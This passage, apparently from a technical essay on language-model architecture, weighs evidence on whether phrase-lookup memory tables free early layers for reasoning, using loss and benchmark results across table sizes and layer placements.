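Another way to test the lookup explanation is to train the same backbone with tables of several sizes and measure the layer shift, loss and reasoning scores for each. Cheng and colleagues found that loss fell steadily as they increased the number of table rows from 258,000 to 10 million. In *Memory Grafting*, loss also fell as the frozen tables grew from 30,000 to 3 million phrases. Neither study reports how the layer shift changed with table size.

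*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report on Alibaba's models, shows why loss alone is not enough. The developers kept the experts fixed and added phrase tables of increasing size. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Table size, in multiples of the 250,000-token vocabulary | Loss | BBH | MATH | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 53.4 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
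| 20 | 1.553 | 57.1 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
| 50 | 1.541 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100 | 1.534 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
| 200 | 1.526 | 56.2 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

Nearly all the improvement in reasoning came with the smallest table, while the loss and the C-Eval score kept improving as the table grew. This could happen if the table frees layers for reasoning, because a small table already covers the most frequent phrases and a larger one mostly adds rare ones. In that case, the layer shift should level off along with the reasoning scores. If the shift kept growing as the loss fell, stored facts or continuations would be a better explanation.

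Two other experiments in the Qwen report are evidence against the depth explanation. In one, the developers removed experts to keep the total number of parameters fixed. Giving the table about a quarter of the budget lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, but BBH went from 65.7 to 65.5 and MATH from 46.0 to 46.6. The experiment did not reproduce Engram-27B's five-point gain on BBH, so some of the improvement in the results table above may come from having more parameters.

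The developers also tested a single memory of fixed size at different layers. The loss was 1.541 with the memory at either layer 2 or layer 25, compared with 1.585 without a memory. At layer 25, the memory still produced 56% of the BBH gain and 78% of the MATH gain seen at layer 2. A memory that late can't free any early layers, so much of the benefit must be possible without freeing them. The larger gains at layer 2 could reflect an advantage of early lookup or chance variation between training runs.

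Benchmark scores may be too noisy to show a trend without several seeds. When Chen and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the size of an Engram table in a 0.73-billion-parameter model, its average score rose from 47.2 to 47.7, then fell to 45.6. In a 1.15-billion-parameter model, it fell from 46.9 to 46.7, then rose to 48.5.

Even if shift and loss move together as the table grows, better training could be the reason. To check this, researchers could measure the shift between the finished baseline and its earlier checkpoints, which differ in loss but have no memory. They could then plot shift against loss for both the checkpoints and the networks with different tables. If all the points fell on one line, researchers would learn little from the shift beyond how well a network predicts. If the memory networks had larger shifts at the same loss, better training could not explain the difference.
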